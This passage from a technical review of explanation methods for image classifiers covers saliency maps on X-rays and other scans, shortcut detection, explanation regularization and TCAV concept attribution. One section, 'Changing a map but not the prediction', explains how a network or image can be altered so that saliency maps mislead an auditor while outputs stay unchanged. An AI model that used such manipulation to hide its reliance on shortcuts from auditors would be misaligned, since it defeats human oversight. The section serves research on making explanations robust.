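Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is not measurement error. They describe a faithfulness test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

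where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the rule for combining them. They call this formula the faithfulness functional and rewrite eight existing tests in its terms, including these four:

| Test | Altered inputs | Assessment of each | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | squared error of the predicted drop, with a minus sign | average |
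| Comprehensiveness | the input without the selected features | drop in the score | none needed |
| Sufficiency | the selected features alone | drop in the score, with a minus sign | none needed |
| Insertion | growing sets of top-ranked features | height of the score | average |

They argue that a faithful explanation is an accurate one, and that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A saliency map that highlights the front wheel could mean that the prediction depends on this wheel, which is false in the bicycle example. It could also mean that the wheel on its own is strong evidence for a bicycle, which is true. The map doesn't show which reading is right. A researcher who picks a test also picks a reading, and has to justify that choice by the setting in which people use the explanation.

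An engineer who plans to crop a watermark out of X-rays needs to know what the model does without it, which comprehensiveness measures. A radiologist who wants to send a colleague only the part of a scan that supports the diagnosis needs to know what the model does with that part alone, which sufficiency measures. The setting may not determine every choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, and find good reasons for one choice of comparison but competing considerations on how to treat joint effects.

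The argument is convincing for conflicts like the one between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where each test measures something a person might want to know. It is weaker for conflicts caused by the choice of replacement values. In a loan table, a replacement can be meaningful, such as the income of a typical approved applicant. But hardly anyone wants to know how a network reacts to patches darker than any real scan, so the result with black patches in the MRI study looks like an artefact rather than another legitimate reading of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the question being asked or part of how the answer is measured. Their framework also leaves out ROAR, because retraining changes the model.

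Researchers can at least check whether their results depend on what replaces the removed features. After choosing a test that fits their purpose, they can repeat it with several plausible replacements, each time including a random feature ranking and an edge detector for comparison. They can then rely only on differences between methods that persist across the replacements.

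## What can saliency maps show on images?

A saliency map can show roughly which parts of an image a network uses for its prediction. It can also help confirm that the network relies on a visible shortcut the user already suspects, but it rarely reveals one that nobody suspects. In a large 2026 test on chest X-rays, adding maps to the network's confidence score barely improved the detection of wrong predictions. Much of the evidence about saliency maps comes from medical images, because radiologists can mark the visible signs of a disease and researchers can compare a map with those marks.

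### Locating the evidence

Networks that diagnose disease from X-rays usually learn from labels for whole images, such as "pneumonia", because outlining the disease on thousands of images takes radiologists a long time. If saliency maps showed where the disease is, they could replace those outlines.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten kinds of findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's brightest point, or the single point a radiologist chose, lies inside the outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had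 complex shapes or appeared in several places. The network detected support devices, such as tubes, very well (area under the ROC curve 0.969), but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside their outlines only 36% of the time.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight saliency methods with a map that used no information about the patient. This map was the average of all the disease outlines in their training and validation data, and it was the same for every X-ray. For collapsed lungs, it did as well as or better than most of the saliency methods. On a scale where 1 means that every diseased pixel ranks above every healthy one, the average map scored 0.142, the best saliency method 0.224, and a network trained on outlines 0.404. They recommend training a network to locate the disease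 if the user wants its location.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether saliency maps remain useful when a model is used at another hospital. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pair of an X-ray and a possible finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per model. The table shows Grad-CAM's hit rates.

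| Findings | Convolutional network | Transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 Stanford findings that radiologists also located | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| All marked findings, NIH | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| All marked findings, Stanford | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| All marked findings, Hanoi | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

Hit rates varied widely between diseases, which the averages don't show. For the convolutional network, the hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH but 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so even a map that didn't depend on the patient's image could often hit it.

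Results on other scans are no better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.41. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none accurately marked the core of the lesion.

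A map can miss the disease and still be faithful to the network, which may recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the saliency method caused the poor results. Hit rates therefore show only that these maps are unreliable for finding disease.

### Exposing a shortcut

The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Finding shortcuts is probably the most famous use of saliency maps. In a 2019 case, LRP maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared on about a fifth of the training photographs of horses.

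Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such discoveries are reliable. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each dataset an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the associated class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

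The researchers then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal. For the tag, the average similarity varied across four saliency methods.

| Images with the tag | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

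The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the plain gradient on the dog photographs, the similarity was slightly higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). All methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no clear shape to highlight. The maps also gave no clear warning if the user did not know about the signal and looked only at images without it.

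The false alarms are consistent with the watermark experiment in *Feature salience*, where the watermark received high scores even for networks that had never seen one in training. The maps, made with the same LRP settings as in the horse case, resembled the output of an edge detector, and the watermark's scores fell substantially when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. The horse network may well have relied on the watermark, but the map alone is weak evidence for this, since it would probably have highlighted the watermark anyway. Adding the watermark to other photographs and running the network again, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their signals, shows directly whether the network relies on it.

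Saliency maps can contain information about a shortcut that people do not notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without it on images of simple shapes. They also trained a classifier to predict from a single saliency map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, where guessing would give 50%. It did well even on maps of images without the shortcut, as long as the images belonged to the class associated with that shortcut. But the classifier had learned from labelled maps of networks with the same shortcut, so the result does not show how to find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

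### Comparing maps from several networks

Comparing maps from two networks on the same images makes the evidence much stronger. Both networks receive the same watermark, so if it ranks higher in one network's maps, the difference must come from the networks.

Hinns and Martens (2025) used such comparisons successfully in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. Their method divides each image into named parts, such as "eyes" or "mane", averages the attribution scores within each part, and combines these averages over many images. Because it groups scores by name, it can find a watermark that appears in a different corner each time.

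The researchers trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with watermarks on varying proportions of the zebra photographs. Once 15% of the zebras had a watermark, the watermark ranked clearly among the most important parts. Accuracy was still similar on fully watermarked and clean test images at that point, and differed by only 3.6 percentage points at 25%. The maps therefore gave an earlier warning than accuracy. But the researchers had included "watermark" in the list of twelve parts that the software looked for, so a user would already have to suspect watermarks to find the problem this way.

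*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a case in which saliency maps revealed a simpler shortcut. Its example network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile", and classified 98% of marked images correctly but only 63% of clean ones. On marked images, the gradient map peaked on the square 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100%. On clean images, the Grad-CAM map still peaked on the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map. A map can therefore reveal a shortcut even when it is absent from the image, though the square's fixed position probably helped.

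Some shortcuts are invisible to people. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot. If one sex is over-represented among the patients with a disease in the training data, the network may use signs of sex to predict the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks to look for this: the network under audit, one that predicts sex, and one that predicts the disease but was trained on data in which the sexes were balanced. For each network, the method ranks regions of the images by their average attribution score.

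If the audited network uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's even after accounting for what both share with the balanced network. A partial correlation measures this. With $r_{AS}$ for the correlation between the rankings of the audited network and the sex predictor, and $r_{AB}$ and $r_{SB}$ for their correlations with the balanced network's ranking, it is

$$\frac{r_{AS}-r_{AB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

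If $r_{AS}$ is 0.6 and both other correlations are 0.8, the partial correlation is −0.11. This gives no sign of a shortcut, because all three networks favour the same regions. If $r_{AS}$ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.69.

On photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations varied with how strongly the training data linked the attribute to the outcome. Weakening the suspicious regions at test time also reduced the gap in accuracy for the worst-off group. The method needs two additional networks, enough data for a balanced training set, and records of the suspected attribute. If sex is recorded but scanner type is not, the method can test a suspicion about sex but cannot identify scanner type as the problem.

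A single map for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some of the images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the comparison for each image and group images with similar patterns. They found several patterns within each dataset, with different error rates. To test the maps, they masked the regions linked to the real task, and the networks became much less accurate. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced the differences between groups of people.

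### Warning that a prediction is wrong

A doctor who sees a highlighted area outside the chest may reasonably suspect that the diagnosis is wrong. A hospital could automate this check because it doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues tested the idea on their two networks, which flagged a finding whenever its score exceeded a threshold. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

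They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1. The researchers compared $E$ with the network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

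| Site | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

These figures are for the convolutional network. For the transformer, concentration scored between 0.522 and 0.536 at the three sites.

The main test was whether a map's concentration helps detect errors beyond what the network's confidence already provides. The researchers fitted an error detector at the NIH that combined the network's confidence with how well its outputs agreed on an X-ray and its mirror image, then added the map's concentration. For both networks at every site, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the area under the curve. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, the area under the curve fell by 0.023.

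It became worse because the relation between maps and errors reversed. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, whereas in Hanoi it was a sign that the flag was correct. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the two sites, so Grad-CAM alone cannot be the cause. Refitting the detector on local data corrected the direction of the relation but produced no clear improvement for flags.

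Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts are always more concentrated than maps for lung infections. Concentrated maps will then seem to indicate correct flags at a hospital where most flags for enlarged hearts are correct, and wrong flags at a hospital where most of them are wrong, even if concentration is unrelated to errors within either disease. In the real data, the relation between concentration and errors within individual findings was close to chance at both the NIH and Hanoi.

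For the convolutional network, the mathematics also explains why a map adds so little. The network ends with global average pooling, which averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells, and then adds up the averages with weights $w_k^c$ and a constant $b^c$ to get the score for class $c$:

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The class activation map applies the same weights in each cell before any averaging, $M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$. Changing the order of the two sums gives

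$$\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij}=Z\,(y^c-b^c)$$

The map therefore shows how the class score, apart from a constant, is distributed over the image. Grad-CAM for this network gives the same map with the negative values set to zero, up to a constant factor, because the slope of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of $A^k$ is $w_k^c/Z$. With four cells, the maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2, so both belong to a score that is 2 above the constant. The map adds only the arrangement of these values, which in this study did little to distinguish errors from correct diagnoses. A confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence for the disease, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct diagnosis. The result was the same for the transformer, which has no such pooling step.

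Confidence was more useful in practice than the maps. Keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi would lower the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%, compared with 50% for keeping the half with the most concentrated maps. Maps did help with missed diseases after local refitting, with improvements of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the combinations of network and external site. But refitting requires labelled cases from the new hospital, and Chapagai and colleagues think those are better used to adjust the thresholds. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network's detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the patients fairly well.

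The concentration measure is coarse, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as high as one that highlights the correct lung. A radiologist might notice such a mistake, but no radiologists read the maps in the study. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a simple automatic check than against any benefit to a careful reader.

### Training for better-located maps

If maps highlight the wrong places, developers can train the network to produce better ones. This is called explanation regularization or explanation-guided learning. Training normally minimises only the prediction error, and this approach adds a penalty for an undesirable map:

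$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{map error}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the map gets. The hope is that a network whose maps highlight the tumour will also base its predictions on the tumour.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,064 brain scans covering three types of tumour. Their penalty required the map of a flipped or cropped scan to match the flipped or cropped map of the original, without using outlines of the tumours.

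| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Area under the insertion curve (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Area under the deletion curve (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumour, but of the three tests of faithfulness, insertion improved, deletion became worse and the third stayed the same. The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, which could mean that the new network gives higher probabilities throughout. Earlier research had also shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a map that highlights only the tumour may leave out evidence the network uses. The study shows that maps can locate the tumour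 better without becoming more faithful, but it covers only one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) examined whether such training removes shortcuts. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. They trained some networks with a penalty on the map and others with extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing.

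Penalising the map increased the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the class. Training on altered images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the networks rely more on the clothes. This training worked best for the square and the background, which masking can remove, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothes. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the same shifted test images. Neither approach reliably made the maps more faithful.

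### Changing a map but not the prediction

A map can change without a change in predictions because the two depend on different properties of the function. The gradient measures slope, and a function can be very steep over a tiny distance while its value hardly changes. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

At $x_2=0$ the gradient is (1, 10), so $x_2$ seems ten times as important as $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ by about 0.0016 increases the output by only 0.01, but the gradient for $x_2$ drops to zero and the feature disappears from the map.

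An attacker can exploit this by changing either the image or the network. For an image $x$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that brings the map $\phi$ close to some target map $m$ while keeping the output the same:

$$\min_\delta\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-m\|^2+\gamma\,|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|^2$$

One can attack the network by adding the sine term to $f=x_1$. This never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it can put an irrelevant feature at the top of the map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attacked images in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), and Heo, Joo and Moon attacked the network in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). A developer could use the attack on the network to hide from an auditor that it relies on a shortcut.

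The attacker's formula has the same two parts as explanation regularization, one for the map and one for the predictions. A better map after explanation regularization is therefore not evidence that the network now uses different features. Even if the developers don't intend to deceive anyone, the training can change the map more than the network's behaviour.

Some methods resist this trick. SmoothGrad's averaging cancels any ripple much finer than the noise it adds. A ripple must be wider to create a false slope that survives the averaging, so it changes the output more and is easier to notice. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the second feature at most 0.01, because completeness limits its score to what the sine term adds to the output. But Integrated Gradients also uses the network's behaviour on the darkened images between the black baseline and the input. A developer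 can change that behaviour to move attribution from one feature to another without affecting predictions on images of normal brightness.

### Do maps help people?

People may find information in a map that automatic measures don't capture, or they may trust the map too much. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions from example images. Some saw explanations, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas but contained no information about the classifier. The control group was worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than the people who saw no explanation.

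Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on an artificial signal, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifiers. Telling participants in advance about possible false signals did not lower the median for SmoothGrad. Only people who received this information together with a concept-based explanation rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2.

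Studies of clinicians are also discouraging. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from the harm done by a systematically biased model. Arun and colleagues cite another in which clinicians who saw saliency maps performed no better than those who saw only the model's prediction. They also report that eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, although its maps hardly change when a network's output layer is random. Clinicians' approval of a method is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it improves their decisions.

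In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists to assess maps from a network that diagnoses a group of muscle diseases. The radiologists marked the affected areas on the same scans, commented on the maps and rated their satisfaction and trust. The network was accurate, but the maps were not specific enough about anatomy and were of limited clinical use. Only five scans had reference outlines, so the study is better evidence of what these radiologists found lacking than of how often maps fail.

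Few researchers measure how explanations affect medical decisions. None of the 14 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* tested whether explanations changed how doctors read the images or did their work, and five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

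## What can concept-based attribution establish?

Concept-based attribution can show that a class score tends to rise or fall when a network's internal activations move slightly in a particular direction. On its own, it cannot show that this direction represents the concept it is named after, or that the effect is large. Its appeal is that users can ask about concepts they can name. A saliency map that highlights a zebra's flank does not show whether the network uses the stripes, the colour or the shape. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets users ask about the stripes directly.

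### How TCAV works

The user collects a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the training data, and in one case 30 images per concept were enough. The user runs each image through the network, records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the striped images from the random ones by these numbers. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the striped images.

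The next step applies the gradient to this internal layer. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h$ the part of the network that computes the zebra score from them. The directional derivative

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move towards "striped". With two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which this number is positive:

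$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of zebra images with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of zebra images}}$$

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random, so the last step is a significance test. Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random images and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of random CAVs, which separate one set of random images from another, because their average is often close to 0.5 but doesn't have to be. The test can remove false findings. In one layer of a widely used network, it rejected "dotted" for zebras despite a high score.

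Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a roughly known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The share of wrong captions differed between networks. Accuracy on images without captions indicated how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture increased as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's TCAV score. This is good evidence that TCAV can work, though a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than most concepts are from each other.

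### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative. Suppose 90 of 100 zebra images have a derivative of +0.001 and the other 10 have −5. The TCAV score is 0.90, which looks like a strong positive influence. But the average derivative is strongly negative, at (90 × 0.001 − 10 × 5)/100, or about −0.5. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could also include the size of the derivatives. The software has already computed them, so reporting their average and spread along with the score takes almost no extra work.

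A TCAV score can also be extreme even when the concept's effect is weak. If the network has no non-linear step after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so all the derivatives have the same sign and the score for a single CAV is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues therefore don't use TCAV on such layers.

### Layers that disagree

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the choice of layer can change the result. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to the activations of an early layer always has the same effect as adding the second to those of a later layer. They prove that this requires the part of the network between the two layers to be linear, apart from a repeating pattern that real networks are unlikely to have. With a ReLU between the layers, for example, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation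 of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single shift in the later layer can match both.

TCAV can give conflicting results for the same concept in different layers of a network. One test used Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images that each contain four objects of various colours, shapes and textures. Combinations such as "solid red squares" define the classes, so the researchers know which concepts matter. For that class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. TCAV's linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so a poorly learned concept was not the cause.

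Such contradictions are a minority. Nicolson and colleagues gave each pair of a concept and a class a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. But 23% of the pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less. With the eight layers tested on ImageNet, a score of 0.5 means that six layers agree on the direction and two show the opposite. Someone who tests only one layer cannot tell whether it disagrees with most of the others, so the researchers recommend testing several.

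### Directions that represent more than their name

Users name a CAV after the images they collected, but its direction may also represent other things. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was, and the two CAVs were almost the same.

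In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class's definition. The researchers consider this score misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the test set. That argument isn't conclusive, because every red object in this version is a triangle, so the network could use red as additional evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. Changing the colour of a triangle and running the network again would be a more direct test.

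A CAV can also be misleading because it consists of the weights of a linear classifier, which can give weight to suppressor variables. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of two activations, while an unrelated disturbance adds equal amounts to both. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first, so the CAV points along (1, −1). If a class score depends only on the second activation and increases with it, the derivative along the CAV is negative for every image and the TCAV score is 0, even though adding the concept would not change the class score. The significance test would not detect this, because the result would be the same with every set of random images. One check is to use the direction from the average random image to the average concept image instead. Here that direction is (1, 0), and the derivative along it is zero.

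A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid, and the CAV has separate weights for each cell. If the stripes in the example images are always on the left, the weights on the right will be close to zero, and the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues show this by plotting the size of the weights in each cell. They also use such CAVs to test whether a network responds to a concept the same way everywhere in the image. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often did no better than random CAVs.

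Nicolson and colleagues' example from medicine combines several of these problems. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested clinical concepts such as "irregular streaks", using 70 images per concept. With random images as the contrast, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Using images without the feature as the contrast raised accuracy to 60–75%. The TCAV scores alone could have led them to report that the network reasons like a dermatologist, since irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions and many scores agreed across layers. But with the second contrast set, the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they captured what distinguishes both concepts from the shared contrast images. The researchers conclude that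 neither set of clinical CAVs can produce meaningful scores.

### The choice of example images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much an explanation depends on the images used to define the concepts. They used two standard collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each collection and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1, an angle of about 85 degrees. Both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well, with average areas under the ROC curve of 0.92 and 0.88.

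Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the concept directions but not the TCAV scores, which can be similar even when the directions are nearly perpendicular. But they found the same dependence on the image collection in two other kinds of concept-based explanation. The first describes a class as a weighted sum of concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The second labels individual units of the network with the concept they respond to most. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels from the two collections, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other.

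The researchers suspect the cause is that the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data, but few collections have the necessary labels. A user can at least repeat the analysis with a second collection and discard findings that change.

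### Hard concepts and long lists

If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, it should be able to recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to recognise the concepts from a standard image network's internal features. They measured performance with average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is.

| Images | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
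|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The class "bathroom" was easier to learn (43.3%) than all five concepts meant to explain it, including toilet (39.9%) and shower (18.8%). The researchers argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule seems too strict, because a network can combine several unreliable signs into a reliable conclusion, as a doctor does with symptoms. The concept classifiers also used features from a different network, so their scores may not show what the explained network can detect. Still, a network is unlikely to rely on a concept that scores 2%.

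Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. In an experiment with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed an image and a list of concepts, asked which were present, and then asked which of four classes the network had predicted. One group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Predictions guessed correctly | Median time per image |
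|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Participants took longer when shown more concepts but did not guess better, and even with 8 concepts they guessed barely better than with example images. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Some existing methods use more than a thousand. A developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list than these participants, who knew little about machine learning. The explanations were also weighted sums of concepts, so the results apply less to a user who tests one suspicion with TCAV.

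### An audit on retinal images

Concept-based explanations increasingly come from large pretrained models that detect concepts directly. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on photographs of the retina. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model that answers questions about an image. The researchers divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them. They correlated how much of a concept's evidence was hidden with how much the model's response for that concept changed, and took a high correlation to indicate faithfulness. The table gives the range of correlations across four datasets.

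| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 0.18–0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.17–0.38 |

Neither model was better for every concept. The vision-language model's answers about blood vessels depended on the relevant parts of the image in all four datasets, while its answers about lesions often depended on them only weakly. Adding a hospital logo to the photographs also affected the concepts differently. A single reliability figure for a whole system would hide these differences.

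With only ten photographs per dataset, the exact figures are uncertain. Images with blacked-out regions are off-distribution, and vessels spread across most of the retina, so the high correlations for vessels may partly reflect how much of the image was hidden. Mollapour and colleagues also examined only the models that detect the concepts, without a diagnostic network, so their results concern whether a report of "lesion" depends on the lesion, not whether a diagnosis does. They say that their method does not prove causation.

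### Building the concepts into the model

TCAV asks about a concept from outside the network, which may represent the image in quite different terms. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build a network that has to compute its output from a set of concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned patterns, supplies up to 16,384 of them. The rest of the network consists of layers that multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. For any one image, these layers therefore reduce to a single list of weights. With $U_{ijk}$ for the strength of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\tilde W^c_{ijk}(U)$ for its weight, the score of class $c$ is

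$$y^c=\sum_k\Big[\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^c_{ijk}(U)\,U_{ijk}\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is the contribution of concept $k$, so the contributions add up exactly to the score. In one example, the network misclassified a basketball scene as volleyball. Concepts that resembled balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, which helps explain the error. Requiring the network to use concepts reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

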